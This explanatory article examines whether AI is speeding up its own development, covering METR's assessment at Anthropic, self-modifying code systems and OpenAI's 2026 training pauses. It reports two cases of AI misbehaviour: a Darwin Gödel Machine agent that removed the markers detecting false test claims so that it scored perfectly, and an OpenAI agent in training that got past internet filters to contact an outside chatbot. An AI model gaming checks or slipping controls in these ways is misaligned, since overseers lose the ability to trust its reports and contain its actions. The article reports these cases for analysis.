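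METR made its own estimate during 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, when it saw unpublished data and interviewed staff. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index showed a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

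METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but called that figure very uncertain. If 80 per cent of the extra speed did come from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

Staff thought AI helped them far more than this. In informal polls, those with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but they could still be consistent with its own estimate. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only twice as fast.

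The assessment has serious limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this criticism but said the details might help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The index uses tasks with easily checked answers, which could exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier years that METR used for comparison.

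The acceleration is also hard to see in public data. Epoch's trend line for publicly released models has stayed almost straight since September 2024, and METR's higher estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Those models' results may show a change that will appear in public data later, or they may just be a few unusually good results.

Doubling the pace once doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. If a better tool makes every researcher twice as productive, progress goes twice as fast and then stays at that speed. The condition in Cunningham and colleagues' model requires the pace to keep rising even if the company stops adding people and chips, and no company has tried stopping. Still, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated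 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by mid-July.

### Work that nobody can score automatically

Some of the best evidence against a strong feedback loop comes from tasks that need judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, which is a large part of METR's job. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

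Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) ran a test closer to real research, giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases is a very small sample, and the models have since improved, but the failures are consistent with what METR saw.

Records of everyday work also suggest slower progress than tests do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam points out that tests need tasks a computer can mark, so they leave out much of the mess of ordinary work. But staff choose what to delegate, and if they hand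 over harder tasks as the models get better, the success rate can stay flat while the models improve. Naam also had hardly any data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible if AI is speeding up the parts of research that a computer can check and doing little for the rest. In that case, how much AI can speed up its own development depends on how much of AI research a computer can check.

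### Programs that evolve

A few systems apply variation and selection directly to code. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel Machine, a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the program could make a change only if it first proved that the change would help. Such proofs are nearly impossible for useful programs, so later systems make a change and test it.

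In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), people supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write a second program that scores the result. Language models propose edits. The system runs each new version, stores the good ones and uses them as starting points for more edits. The models were trained on a great deal of code and propose changes that might work, so the process is close to guided variation, with selection added afterwards.

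AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the first improvement in 56 years. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. And it cut the time needed to train Gemini, the model that proposes AlphaEvolve's edits, by 1 per cent by speeding up a calculation used in the training.

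That last result is a feedback loop, but a weak one. Matching a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would take about 109 separate 1 per cent savings each year.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, applies the same idea to the program that does the editing. It begins with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read and change files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent rewrites its own code. The new version attempts a set of real programming problems. If it still works, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system is more likely to pick agents with higher scores and fewer offspring.

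After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on a test called SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent. On a second test, which covered several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 31 per cent. The agents had invented better tools for editing files and had begun to generate several solutions and choose among them. Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped, because some of the best agents descended from them.

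A rise in score from 20 to 50 per cent in a run of about two weeks is a rate of some 24 million darwins, more than eight times that of METR's horizons since 2024. But the score could then double only once more, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. The system also improved only how the agent used its language model, and the model itself never changed. People had trained the model, chosen the tests, written the rule for picking parents and paid for the computers.

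Selection also rewarded cheating. The researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims, without fixing the problem.

Later systems have mostly changed how selection works. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025) is designed to waste fewer attempts, and it found a record-breaking way of packing 26 circles into a square after trying only about 150 programs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), from Schmidhuber's group, rates an agent partly by how well its descendants do, because the group had found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would become. Selection then favours the ability to improve as well as the ability to solve today's problems. People still choose the problems, and the method works only where a computer can mark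 the answers.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also interrupt the process, as OpenAI did more than once in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after finding that GPT-6 Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent in training got past filters that were supposed to keep it off the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. It planned to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

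A two-week pause makes little difference to the long-run trend. If time horizons double every 110 days, a complete halt of two weeks leaves them about 8 per cent shorter than they would have been, and OpenAI's August pause was only partial. But the pauses show that the people who run these systems can still delay their successors, which they couldn't do if the models trained those successors on computers outside the company's control.

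Even if AI companies can slow down, they may not choose to. In July more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagreed. METR was inside Anthropic when Amodei made his appeal, and its estimate that the company's progress had doubled in speed is for the following month.
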